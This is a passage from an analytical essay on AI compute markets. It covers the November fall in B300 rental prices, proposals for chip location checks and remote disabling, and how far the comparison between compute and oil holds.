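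SemiAnalysis attributed only part of the weakness to the US rule on renting to Chinese companies, which it expected to send chips from Southeast Asia to American customers. It attributed SpaceX's cuts to the company's short leases and the many new Nvidia chips due in 2027. Brokers mentioned another cause in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, which suggests that some developers had committed to more capacity than they could use.

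The timing also suggests that the rule was not the main cause, since B300 rents started to fall about five weeks before it took effect on November 19. Some owners may have acted early, because Washington had been discussing limits since August and Nvidia had been restricting its customers' Chinese business for months. But only thousands of B300s came up for sale, while JPMorgan's estimate implies that manufacturers shipped roughly 310,000 AI chips in an average week of 2026. A few thousand unexpected chips can still lower short-term rents, because most new chips go straight to buyers who ordered them long in advance. The rule probably deepened a fall that would have happened anyway.

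If rents keep falling, cloud companies will have less power to choose their customers, just as Nvidia would if there were a glut of chips. Governments will still be able to forbid a sale or rental by law, but companies with empty data centers will lobby harder against such bans.

### Location checks and remote disabling

A chipmaker currently has little control over a chip after selling it. Two proposed technologies would make owning a chip more like renting one.

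A location check would confirm roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind for its customers. The check can help reveal smuggling, but it does not identify the person using the chip, who may be renting it from another continent.

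Remote disabling would go further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews one design in which each chip has an allowance that shrinks as it computes, and it needs a new digital licence to continue. Thousands of small security circuits would check the licence, taking up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip down.

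If its licence lasted 30 days, the owner in the worked example would be no safer than a renter on 30 days' notice, despite having paid the full price of the chips. A cloud company gives up rent when it disconnects a customer, whereas a chipmaker that let a licence lapse would already have its money and would risk only future sales. Carrying out a threat to disable chips remotely could therefore cost the chipmaker less than disconnecting a customer costs a cloud company.

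Ansari cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chipmakers began in 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Chips already in use would be unaffected, unless an operator agreed to use their existing performance counters for monitoring.

Nvidia objects that a built-in off switch would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack. The objection is serious for chips that run hospitals or power grids. An owner with physical control of a chip might also remove or bypass the restriction. Ansari argues that because no chip is completely tamper-proof, designers should aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. But this helps only if the owner lets inspectors in, and a government that had decided to break its promises might refuse.

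Buyers may also object because they would be giving a foreign government power over machines on their own soil. China's regulator has raised this concern about the H20. If American chips had tracking or shutdown features, Huawei could advertise that its own chips lack them. Supporters of location checks can reply that proof of a chip's location would let Washington approve sales it might otherwise refuse or delay, as it did in the Gulf. This argument is reasonable for location checks but much weaker for shutdown features, which would leave the buyer permanently dependent on the seller's government.

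### How far the comparison with oil holds

People call compute the new oil for different reasons. IAPS wants governments to treat compute as a strategic resource, and argues that it is valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce. Companies that want to run a market for compute also use the comparison. CME has likened its GPU futures to oil futures, and Kristensen, Wender and Anthony (2024) used the phrase in *Commodification of Compute* to promote their own trading platform.

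IAPS is right that compute is valuable to AI companies, and cites a report that OpenAI spent nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. But a country without oil soon has no working trucks, ships or farms, while losing AI compute would mostly stop AI services and research. This difference will shrink as more businesses come to depend on AI.

Compute is more concentrated than oil. OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, produced about half the world's oil in 1973, while TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But oil producers owe their position to geology, whereas other countries can in principle learn to make advanced chips, even if it takes decades.

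IAPS cites the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 as evidence that oil can be controlled. Japan had at most about two years' supply, and its leaders went to war partly because they expected to grow weaker every month. AI chips have no set date when they stop working, so their owner has less reason for a desperate move. But a government that believed AI would decide the balance of power might see its shrinking share of the world's compute much as Japan's leaders saw their shrinking oil supply.

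The argument from scarcity needs more qualification. IAPS notes that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation. But a B200 has about eight times the total processing performance of an A100, the flagship of 2020, so each unit of computing power has become much cheaper. Compute is scarce because demand has grown even faster than supply, and November's fall in rents suggests that the shortage can ease within weeks.

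Oil is also a poor comparison for purchased chips because a customer burns it once, while a chip computes for years. A ban on chip sales mainly stops the buyer from adding more chips, whereas an oil embargo stops machines that already work. IAPS also compares compute with steel production capacity, which fits chips better because a country that can no longer import steelmaking equipment keeps its existing mills, which slowly become outdated.

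Ornn, which sells the kind of price index it says compute needs, expects compute to follow oil in developing reference prices and futures. It says these always follow once governments start to fight over a commodity. Oil futures arrived in 1983, ten years after the embargo, but rare earths still had no liquid futures market in 2025, fifteen years after the dispute with Japan. GPU futures may well arrive sooner than oil futures did, since exchanges have already designed them. Their success will depend on whether enough traders accept one chip's hourly rent as a fair guide to the price of the many kinds of compute people buy.
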